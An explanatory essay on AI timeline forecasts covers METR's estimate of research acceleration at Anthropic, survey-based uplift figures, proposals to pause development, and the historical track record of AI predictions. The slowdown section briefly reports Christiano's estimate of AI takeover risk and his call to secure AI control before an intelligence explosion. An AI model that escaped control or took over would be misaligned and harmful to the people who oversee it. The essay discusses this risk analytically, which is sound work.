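Tadepalli's earlier article had shown that researchers would need to work about seven times as fast for AI to make overall progress 1.6 times as fast. Someone who works seven times as fast is worth more than seven people, and he now calculated that a sevenfold speed-up is worth about as much as 49 times the staff, the square of seven. Anthropic should therefore prefer dismissing 98% of its researchers, or losing 91% of its computing for experiments, to giving up the best AI models. He doubted that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either exchange.

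OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. As Tadepalli read the results, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Converted the same way, either answer implies an uplift of only about 1.3, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

The estimates of labour uplift differ enormously.

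| Basis of the estimate | How many times as fast researchers work |
|---|---|
| Informal polls of Anthropic's staff | 12 |
| Working back from METR's doubling | About 10 |
| Eight times as much code, if coding was half of the work | 2.8 |
| OpenAI's survey, compared with using GPT-5.2 | 1.3 |

The third row uses a figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. If half of the work is coding, a formula like Cotra's gives an uplift of the square root of eight. Even this may be too high, because AI often writes longer programs than people would, and people now ask for code they would once have done without.

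Tadepalli suspected that the wording of the Anthropic polls inflated the answers, since people who readily say they work 12 times as fast might hesitate to claim they are 1,100% more productive. He had written his review of METR's report in eight hours and thought it would have taken a full working week without AI. He could easily have reported that fivefold gain as his uplift, although it applied to one burst of work.

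The survey also has weaknesses. It compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, so it left out any help GPT-5.2 already gave. Its respondents worked at OpenAI, while METR studied Anthropic. Few researchers have had to choose between a model and 40% of their colleagues, so their answers may be little more reliable than the emoji polls. Tadepalli himself expected the true uplift to be slightly higher than 1.3.

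### Extra computing for experiments

If AI made researchers only slightly faster, something else must have caused the rest of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli pointed out that it had not ruled out faster growth in the compute researchers use for experiments. Cotra had assumed that experiment compute stayed on trend.

He used a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to estimate the effect. In that model, doubling the computing for experiments relative to the old trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gives no extra help. Cotra's simpler formula gives 1.21. In her formula, software progress triples in speed when labour uplift multiplied by the increase in experiment computing equals 9, so doubling the computing cuts the necessary uplift from 9 to 4.5.

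Tadepalli thought it extremely likely that Anthropic had added computing in this way. When researchers become more productive, a company gains more from each computer it gives them, so leaving the researchers' supply unchanged would be odd. He expected the added computing to explain roughly as much of the acceleration as AI uplift did.

His two estimates, 1.12 and 1.24, still multiply to only about 1.4, well short of METR's result of 2, though this matches what METR found with all developers included. Either Anthropic's progress has accelerated less than METR thought, or its researchers get more help from AI than the OpenAI survey implies. METR saw redacted details of Anthropic's bottlenecks that may settle this.

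The forecast dates depend partly on what is causing the acceleration. If most of it comes from better AI, each improvement can speed up the next without any new hardware. If it comes from giving researchers more computers, the acceleration can continue only as long as the company can buy more or take them from other uses.

### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli also objected to the last step of the forecast, from SAR to TED-AI. An AI could be better than any person at AI research and still be unable to replace top experts in law, medicine or management. People who expect superintelligence decades from now often give this as their reason. They think progress will depend on collecting data in each field, which may be slow no matter how many automated researchers a company has. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli found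 such a bottleneck plausible, but said he had not thought about it enough to argue for it.

Current AI systems need far more examples than people do to learn the same thing. Kokotajlo replied in the discussion with Erdil that automated researchers would work on this weakness too. He expected it to disappear fairly quickly once research accelerated, leaving AI that learns flexibly from all kinds of experience. Christiano also argued, in his interview with Patel, that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be too capable for people to compete with.

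These answers describe how the step could happen but don't show that it would be quick. AI research suits automation unusually well because a company can run a new program and measure whether it is better, whereas nobody can test a new way of managing a hospital thousands of times a day. An AI that learns from as few examples as a person would need much less data from such tests, but its builders would still have to find out whether it had learned the right thing. The AI Futures Project thinks SAR will probably arrive in 2027 but gives a range of 35% to 65% for TED-AI, which allows for some delay at this step, though not for decades.

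### Google DeepMind's recovery

If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the companies with the best internal models should get further ahead of the others. Many people thought this was happening in 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued that Google DeepMind had dropped out of the leading group, and Tadepalli had come to see the field as a race between OpenAI and Anthropic. Six months before he wrote, Google's best public model was far behind theirs. Then DeepMind released Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, which did extremely well on tests.

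Tadepalli had not seen a good explanation of how DeepMind, with weaker internal models, could catch up if such models were the main source of progress. DeepMind's results on research automation looked closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. He conceded that there was probably still a gap between the companies' unreleased models.

A large company can also catch up by spending more on computing or by copying methods that its rivals have shown to work, so DeepMind's recovery is fairly weak evidence about how fast Anthropic's researchers are. It is stronger evidence against the idea that the first company to automate part of its research will gain a lead that nobody else can close.

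Tadepalli also found the reaction to METR's report one-sided. Some people had posted that the report made them feel physically ill. A forecaster who moves a date two years earlier because of a report like METR's should be equally willing to move it later when a survey or a competitor's success supports doing so.

### Mowshowitz's position

Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the dates should move earlier, but by less than the AI Futures Project had moved them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, published four days before Tadepalli's article, he put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed development. He worried that some people had begun to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

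Mowshowitz was puzzled that METR's report had surprised so many forecasters. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Yet six weeks earlier Anthropic had publicly estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times for its Opus 5.5 model, and staff at the leading companies had been saying for months that progress was accelerating. Mowshowitz had already moved his own dates and needed only a small change. He argued that anyone who makes a large change should conclude that their earlier forecast was badly made.

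This is partly fair. Companies seeking investment benefit from claiming that their research is accelerating, so forecasters had reason to discount the claims until someone independent had seen the data. METR's report was the first such check, and a forecaster who trusts METR more than Anthropic should have changed their forecast more on 5 November than when Anthropic first made its claims. But this does not justify a larger change than the evidence supports, and the part of the evidence that can be checked still allows figures as low as 1.1.

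Mowshowitz thought a good plan should work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027, because when growth is accelerating, a small difference in how fast it accelerates can move the date by years.

### Leaders who say that the singularity has begun

While forecasters argued about 2027, several business leaders were saying that the singularity had already started. They included Altman and Clark, whose remarks came in July and October, and Elon Musk, who said in January that "we have entered the singularity". In August, Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered it on 1 January and that Stripe had been operating on that basis since. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind more cautiously placed humanity in its "foothills". Kahn (2026) collected these statements for Fortune in *Welcome to the singularity* and noted that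 the Collisons called the word "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

The Collisons had numbers to support their claim. Since January, the number of companies incorporating through a Stripe service had more than doubled, and new registrations with Stripe were up 50% on the year before. The median new customer was earning 50% more than its counterpart a year earlier. Official American data analysed by the Nasdaq Economic Institute showed a 20% rise in one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. The institute attributed the difference to AI tools letting one person do work that used to require employees.

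The most striking evidence from science came from OpenAI, which in October released 722 mathematical papers, all written by an unreleased model. The papers addressed more than 370 open problems.

Of these large changes, the one in mathematics is closest to what Vinge described. A boom in small businesses shows that AI is useful, but AI could be useful without surpassing its users. None of the leaders named a measurement that would have come out differently if the singularity had not begun. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence sooner than almost anyone, yet he still thinks AI research will be automated in the future and has not been already. By his account, people such as the Collisons are describing the conditions that precede an intelligence explosion.

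### What a deliberate slowdown would do

Many of the people who forecast early dates also wanted to prevent their forecasts from coming true. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. Lifland and colleagues asked for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they thought no company was on course to make a SAR safe. They also expected China to be able to steal the method for training one.

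*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a narrower proposal from Christiano, who wanted companies to stop improving their algorithms until their security and their methods of controlling AI were good enough. He argued for doing this before an intelligence explosion began, because once it was under way, somebody might steal a dangerous system that a company had held back, and slowing down would have far greater drawbacks.

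How the dates change depends on what slows down. Suppose SAR would arrive in September 2027 at the present pace, ten months after the AI Futures Project's forecast.

| Policy | When SAR would arrive |
|---|---|
| No slowdown | September 2027 |
| Progress returns to its speed before October 2025 | July 2028 |
| One-year pause in algorithms, while training computing keeps growing | June 2028 |
| One-year pause in both | September 2028 |

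The second row doubles the ten remaining months to twenty. The third row is based on the assumption that software supplied half of past progress. Software would then supply three quarters of progress at today's doubled speed, so a pause in algorithms would remove three quarters of a year's progress. None of these dates accounts for further acceleration, and all of them depend on every leading company taking part and nobody continuing in secret. Computers built during a pause could also speed up research when it resumed, recovering some of the lost time.

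People who think a slowdown is likely should already account for it in their forecasts. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within a year nearer 10% than 1%, and said it would be significantly higher if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. His one in three chance of superintelligence within a year applies only if development does not slow, so his overall chance must be lower.

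## How the forecasts compare and how they have fared

The table lists the main forecasts discussed so far and how each stood in December 2026.

| Forecaster and year | Event | Method | Date | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | Infinite human population | Equation fitted to past population | 13 November 2026, give or take 5.5 years | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Judgement, based mostly on hardware | More probable than not before 2000 | Failed |
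| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | Hardware trend, several routes | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Moravec, late 1990s | Robots that start to rival human intelligence | Brain's computing power and falling prices | By 2050 | Open; the hardware came roughly on time |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI, then the singularity | As Moravec, with faster-falling prices | 2029 and 2045 | Open |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Human brain emulation | Simulation of 100,000 possible futures | Median 2064, if it arrives | Open |
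| Altman, 2017 | Merger of people and machines | Other people's guesses | 2025–2075 | Not checkable |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Computing needed to train a mind | Median about 2050 | Open; she later moved it to about 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | Survey of 2,778 researchers | 50% chance by 2047 | Open |
| *AI 2027* team, 2025 | Superintelligence | Task-length trend, then faster research | December 2027 in the story | Open; events are running behind it |
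| Metaculus, late 2026 | One system passes four tests | Combined forecasts of the site's users | Median November 2030 | Open |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Several trends, mostly from Anthropic | 2027 | Open |
| Business leaders, 2026 | Singularity | Faster growth in business and science | Already begun | Not checkable |

Two of the thirteen forecasts have failed, nine are open, and two can't be checked because nobody defined what would count as the event. Five of the open forecasts have a date before the end of 2030. If those dates pass without the event, not all five will be equally wrong, because Vinge gave a range, Kurzweil has a bet with written rules, and the Metaculus date is only a median. The *AI 2027* team wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* that it "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year".

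Most of the forecasts extend a trend to a threshold that the forecasters think matters. Moravec and Kurzweil extended the fall in computing prices until a brain's worth of computing became affordable. The *AI 2027* team extended the growth in the length of tasks AI can do until it reached the length they thought a superhuman coder would need. The thresholds have been less reliable than the trends. Computing became about as cheap as Moravec expected, but machines did not gain human abilities as a result. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, had criticised many forecasters who date AI by computing power for not trying to show that it needs no new insights. Von Foerster's threshold, an infinite population, was clear, but population growth stopped following his trend.

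The forecasters base their dates on growth in different quantities, which include population, computing per dollar, the efficiency of algorithms and AI's own contribution to research. They also disagree about whether growth speeds up further growth. Von Foerster and the AI Futures Project assume that it does, so in their forecasts most of the change comes shortly before the predicted date. Cotra's 2020 model and Sandberg's don't account for AI speeding up research, so their dates will be too late if METR's findings at Anthropic hold up and extend to other fields.

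Forecasters also mean different things by "arrival". Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to become much more productive. A forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

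### A collection of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala examined whether published dates for human-level AI were reliable as a group. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the middle of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median estimate of a group of experts. If a forecaster gave a date only for AI below or above human level, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

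Any such rule distorts some predictions. This one would turn Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 into 2017. AI Impacts, the group behind the large surveys of researchers, later pointed out in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that the rule can assign dates fifty years apart to "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years", though people who use the two phrases probably mean much the same.

The predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even when those after 2100 were excluded, and later predictions agreed with one another no better than earlier ones. Forecasters most often put the date 16 to 25 years ahead, as in 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. Because the two groups' predictions were almost the same, Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise helped.

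They had expected this from research on expert judgement, which finds that experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback. No AI researcher has ever had feedback on a date for human-level AI. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives an example of how badly credentials can mislead. Four people with long experience of computing or its theory wrote the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting. They divided the problem up sensibly and hoped for a significant advance in one summer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, argued in 1965 that early successes in AI kept leading to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties. Dreyfus was right, although a careful reader would have trusted the Dartmouth group on the evidence available at the time.

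### What the re-examination changed

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. One column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as a possible entry, but no column recorded whether the person was an expert. That entry applied to 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups, because they had given reasons on one occasion and relied on their own authority on another. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this reading was a mistake.

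AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and by adding some missing predictions, which left 65 predictions. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030. AI Impacts then sorted people by occupation, and Armstrong recalculated how far ahead each group's dates were.

| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Share 10–25 years ahead, all periods | Share over 75 years ahead, all periods |
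|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, in some cases by decades, but the samples are small, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000. The table also can't show who is right. AGI researchers may expect early dates because they know more, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected early dates.

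A second conclusion failed for a different reason. Armstrong and Sotala found that the 15 predictions whose dates had passed were spread much like the whole collection, and inferred that newer predictions probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that failed predictions will include a disproportionate number of short-range ones. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predict that AI will arrive in 10, 20 and 30 years. If it has not arrived by the end of 2010, all three 10-year groups have failed, but only two of the 20-year groups and one of the 30-year groups. So if the failed predictions are spread like the whole collection, newer predictions must be spread differently from older ones.

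The popular joke that AI is always twenty years away has more support. Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, and the correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years until its forecast date was only 0.13. This suggests that forecasters learned little over time, but it doesn't prove they were irrational. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, and never sees a reason to change that figure, will always have a median forecast of about twenty years away.

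The expected wait has shortened in recent forecasts instead of staying constant. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus median for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, so the wait fell from about 50 years to about seven. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, it fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023.

### The Maes–Garreau claim

Another popular theory is that people predict that the technology that would save them from death will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her male colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers. For a 1993 talk in Linz called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared them with the years the forecasters would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks later wrote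 that the years matched for every forecaster.

Maes didn't publish the talk or keep the data. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, turned the story into a law in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*, adding the name of the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope. Kelly's law is that most favourable predictions about future technology will come true, if they do, within the forecaster's lifetime. The singularity predictions he collected didn't support the law, since only half of them fit it, even on the generous assumption that everybody lived to 100.

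Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version, in which people expect AI at the very end of their lives. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of it. AI Impacts compared forecasters' ages with how many years away they predicted AI would be. If everyone placed AI at the end of their own life, each extra year of age would shorten the predicted wait by about a year, and the correlation would be strongly negative. It was −0.017, practically zero.

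Kelly's looser version is too easy to satisfy. A forty-year-old who expects to live to 85 and predicts AI in twenty years fits the law, even without having thought about death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* leaves open the possibility that the stricter version holds for mind uploading, the subject of Maes's talk, because uploading might save someone's life directly and human-level AI might not. Nobody can check this without her data. For human-level AI, the result is evidence against wishful thinking as a major influence on the predicted dates.

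### Which way the errors run

The best-known early forecasts gave dates that were too early, both for particular abilities and for the whole transition. Muehlhauser quotes Herbert Simon predicting in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Some of Simon's colleagues thought that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, so they were wrong about what the ability would lead to as well as when it would come. The median wait predicted in AI Impacts' data was 30 years, and all six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter one. If each had an even chance of being above or below the median, that would happen only 1.6% of the time.

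Some researchers were less hopeful. Of the 67 computer scientists in Michie's 1972 survey, only 27% expected human-level AI within twenty years. By 1977 John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth meeting, gave a range of "five to 500 years", which is so wide that it is unlikely to be wrong.

Most recent forecasts of particular abilities have underestimated how fast AI would progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters underestimated AI's scores on mathematics and general-knowledge tests in 2021 and again in 2023, and that AI experts underestimated them even more. The largest miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, described in Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Their median date for AI solving a great open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was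 about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to such a problem in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Todd himself had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Forecasters' psychology can't be the whole explanation, because statistical models also underestimated progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests into one scale and extends the trend. Its model would have underestimated the latest year's progress, and by more when it included data from before 2023, when progress was slower. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 check of 64 settled questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence of the opposite error, with forecasters expecting faster progress than occurred.

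Part of the contrast arises because some errors can't be detected yet. Until the transition happens, a forecast of it can only be shown to be too early. A 1990 forecast that machines would overtake people in 2150 may be wrong by more than a century, but nobody can show that yet. A distant date for a particular ability can be shown to be too late as soon as the ability appears, as happened with the mathematics forecast, but a 2040 date can't be shown to be too early until 2040. Questions about what score AI will reach by a fixed day avoid both problems. Most forecasters guessed too low on those as well, so the recent tendency to predict test results too late isn't just a product of which errors can be detected.

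The transition also can't happen until the last of the necessary abilities is developed. A forecaster can predict nineteen abilities too late and still predict the transition too early if it depends on a twentieth that nobody is testing. The gap Naam found between AI's test results and its work inside AI companies may be a sign of this.

The reasons for the errors have changed too. In 1955 a leading computer, the IBM 701, had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected human-level AI soon was assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the brain wastes almost all of its capacity. Todd erred in early 2025 because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged low test scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as more like one from 10% to 12%, when it is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

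Simon was too early and Todd was too late, so their errors don't justify adding twenty years to today's forecasts or subtracting some. *AI 2027* is a useful check because it put the transition earlier than almost any other forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. So the most aggressive well-known forecast was somewhat too fast, while most others were too slow over the same period.

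Technical forecasts have also done better than political ones. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) judges that most of the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like* held up, but most of those about politics and culture did not. The successful predictions included chatbots that write notes to themselves and the size of the largest training run in 2024. Any date that assumes governments and companies won't slow development relies partly on a political forecast.

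### Who publishes a date

People who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a forecast than people who expect it later. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers expect human-level AI within fifteen years and half of them publish a date, while only one in eight of the other 80 do. Half of the published dates will then fall within fifteen years, though only a fifth of the researchers expect AI that soon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought its own database probably had this bias.

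AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes subtler forms of publication bias. If ten people write books about life in 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it, while those who expect it later may not. People who collect predictions can add to the bias. The database recorded the Turing-test bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but not as one by Kapor, who had taken the other side.

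Surveys are less biased toward exciting forecasts, because people answer whether or not they have something exciting to say. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. In one survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2062, compared with 2051 in public statements. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements and the rest gave roughly the same dates, so AI Impacts estimated that the bias was less than a decade.

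AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who think human-level AI is achievable soon are more likely to work on it. AGI researchers' forecasts are about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers. This selection effect could explain roughly that much at most, since some of the gap may reflect real knowledge.

The published dates are also not fully independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one version of the collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Ideas could spread easily within the first two groups, so their members may have repeated one another's mistakes.

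80,000 Hours counts the heads of AI companies among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress, though still too optimistic, and points out that they also know the most about the next generation of systems. Their forecasts could still be right even though they are biased toward early dates, having chosen the work and needing investors.

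## Arguments about whether the date can be predicted at all

Past forecasts may have been wrong because their methods were poor, in which case better methods would help. Some writers make the stronger claim that no method could give a reliable date.

### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods. He was attacking theories such as Marxism, whose supporters claim to have found laws of historical development. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the core of his argument:

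1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict scientifically how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper defended that step by arguing that anyone who could say today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. McDonough gives the example of Malthus, whose forecast of mass starvation failed because he could not know what people would later learn about farming. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on Popper's preface, notes that Popper also claimed to have formally proved that no predictor, human or machine, can scientifically predict its own future results.

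Whether this rules out predicting a date for human-level AI depends on how much of a discovery a forecaster has to foresee. *Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?* quotes a version by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to spell the concept out. In his example, someone in the Stone Age who predicts the wheel has to explain what a wheel is, and has then invented it. But they could predict that within ten years somebody would find a way for two people to move a load that now takes six. That prediction has a date and can be tested, and it doesn't require describing a wheel. Forecasts of AI likewise state what a machine will be able to do and leave open how it will work.

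Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives the example of people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build one. The article's main objection is that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people don't know yet, then nobody knows it yet, but this doesn't show that such knowledge will be large in scope or will upset any particular prediction. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, was much closer to Popper and thought that future science is largely hidden from us. Yet he too saw no problem in predicting that somebody will make a certain discovery, only in saying what it will consist of.

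People can sometimes predict when they will learn something without knowing what they will learn. In 1990 the planners of the Human Genome Project expected to read the human genome in about fifteen years, and the project took thirteen. They couldn't have written down the sequence in advance, but they knew the genome's length and had a method that worked, so they could estimate how much work remained. Nobody has a comparable estimate for human-level AI. Popper's argument that we can't predict future knowledge therefore doesn't rule out predicting a date, but it gives a good reason to distrust a date reached by listing the missing discoveries and guessing how long each will take.

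A forecaster can avoid such a list by using trends. In *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (1959), a review of Popper's book, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse found the argument inconclusive because the growth of knowledge itself depends on historical conditions. He was writing about politics, not technology, but some of these conditions, such as the number of researchers and the price of computers, change steadily enough to forecast. If they largely determine how fast a field advances, forecasters may be able to predict its speed even if they can't predict its discoveries.

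The biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb applied reasoning like Popper's to the singularity in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (Loeb, 2015), which compared AI to space travel. Rockets improved quickly, but astronomers meanwhile found that the universe was far larger than anyone had thought, so the goal receded faster than the rockets advanced. Loeb argued that neuroscientists likewise keep finding that the brain is more complicated than engineers assume, and that nobody can say how long it will take to copy something whose nature is still unknown. But the discovery of distant galaxies didn't make the Moon harder to reach, and Loeb's argument, like Allen's complexity brake, counts mainly against dates that depend on copying the brain. He himself expected fairly crude artificial networks to make whole professions obsolete.

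### Whether anyone will recognise the signs

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) makes a claim about evidence instead of logic. It begins with an experiment that psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back mainly because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has too, so they can all leave without embarrassment.

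He predicted that human-level AI would arrive without any such alarm. There might be many signs, but people would always be able to explain them away. When a machine does something impressive, they may learn that the task was easier than it looked, as many concluded after a computer beat the world chess champion. Progress also depends on what the best-informed people know, while most experts judge it by what they know themselves.

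Even the best-informed people can be wrong. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. Yudkowsky chose these cases, in which the inventors were too pessimistic, but Good and Simon were too optimistic. Yudkowsky accepted that people also say "fifty years" when it really is fifty years. He argued that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty, so the feeling is no guide to the date.

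Later events in both stories weaken his conclusion. After the disappointing season that prompted Wilbur's remark, the brothers built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of many wing shapes, and their next glider flew well. In 1942 Fermi's team counted neutrons as they added layers to their pile of uranium and graphite, and from the counts they worked out in advance roughly which layer would start the reaction. They could do this because they knew from theory that each splitting atom had to cause, on average, at least one more to split. So people can predict an event shortly beforehand if they have access to the measurements and know what value to look for.

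METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic is the closest equivalent to Fermi's neutron counts. But nobody knows how large a speed-up would make the process self-sustaining, and forecasters still disagree about how much of the doubling was caused by AI, so the finding is the kind of ambiguous evidence that Yudkowsky calls smoke.

A commenter on his essay suggested that people could train themselves to respond to a sign chosen beforehand, as children do in fire drills. Anthropic had done something similar in its safety policy, which set a doubled pace as a threshold, but the company and METR still disagreed about whether the evidence showed that it had been reached.

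In other respects 2026 has not gone as Yudkowsky feared. He thought there was a substantial chance that a breakthrough would come with almost no visible sign outside a secret project, but this year's signs have been public and widely debated. He also thought that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible "beyond a one- or two-year horizon". The November forecasts for 2027 fall within that horizon, so his argument is much stronger against dates such as 2045.

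### Why steady trends can be forecast

Some technological change is predictable, and two researchers have measured how predictable. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change), and n is a random shock. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a bad year has a permanent effect. A forecaster who draws a straight trend line instead assumes that a bad year is only a temporary departure from it, which makes the forecast look more certain than it should.

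To forecast, one takes the average change over the past m years and assumes that it continues. Leaving aside a small correction, the average squared error for a forecast τ years ahead is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term in the brackets comes from new shocks adding up. The second comes from having estimated the drift imperfectly, a mistake that the forecast repeats every year. With five years of data, the two terms are equal at five years ahead. At twenty years ahead they are 20 and 80, so most of the uncertainty is about the underlying rate.

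Farmer and Lafond tested this on technologies ranging from transistors to Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts from different past years, each up to twenty years ahead and based only on the five most recent changes in cost. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts. The squared errors were about twice as large as expected until Farmer and Lafond allowed for good and bad years coming in runs. They had dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because the costs of those 13 had not clearly fallen. This makes the results look somewhat better than they should, since a forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies would keep improving.

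Their main example was solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year. They considered a rival technology that cost a third as much in 2013 and stayed at that price. The table gives the chance, calculated with their formula, that solar panels will be cheaper than the rival after a given time.

| Years from 2013 | Chance that solar panels are cheaper |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 11 | 50% |
| 20 | 78% |
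| 32 | 90% |

This is close to the best case for predicting a date, because the trend is long and fairly steady and the threshold is known exactly. Even so, the middle 80% of the probability covers 27 years. If the forecaster knew the rival's price only to within a factor of ten either way, the central date could move by 23 years in either direction. The thresholds in forecasts based on the brain's computing power or on the time horizon needed to automate coding are at least that uncertain, though the trends are faster, so the uncertainty shifts the date less.

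The solar forecast has done reasonably well so far. By 2024, panels sold for roughly ten cents a watt on the world market, well below the central forecast of 27 cents but inside the 95% range. A looser calculation in the same paper did badly. Farmer and Lafond extended the growth in solar use and found that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and a smaller share of all energy. Solar's share of the market cannot keep doubling every few years, even though the price of a panel can keep falling at the same rate for decades.

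A second forecasting method helps less when it tends to make the same errors as the first. Wright's law predicts cost from the total number of units produced, while other forecasts predict it from the passage of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. Several trends that point to the same year for AI may likewise share an error.

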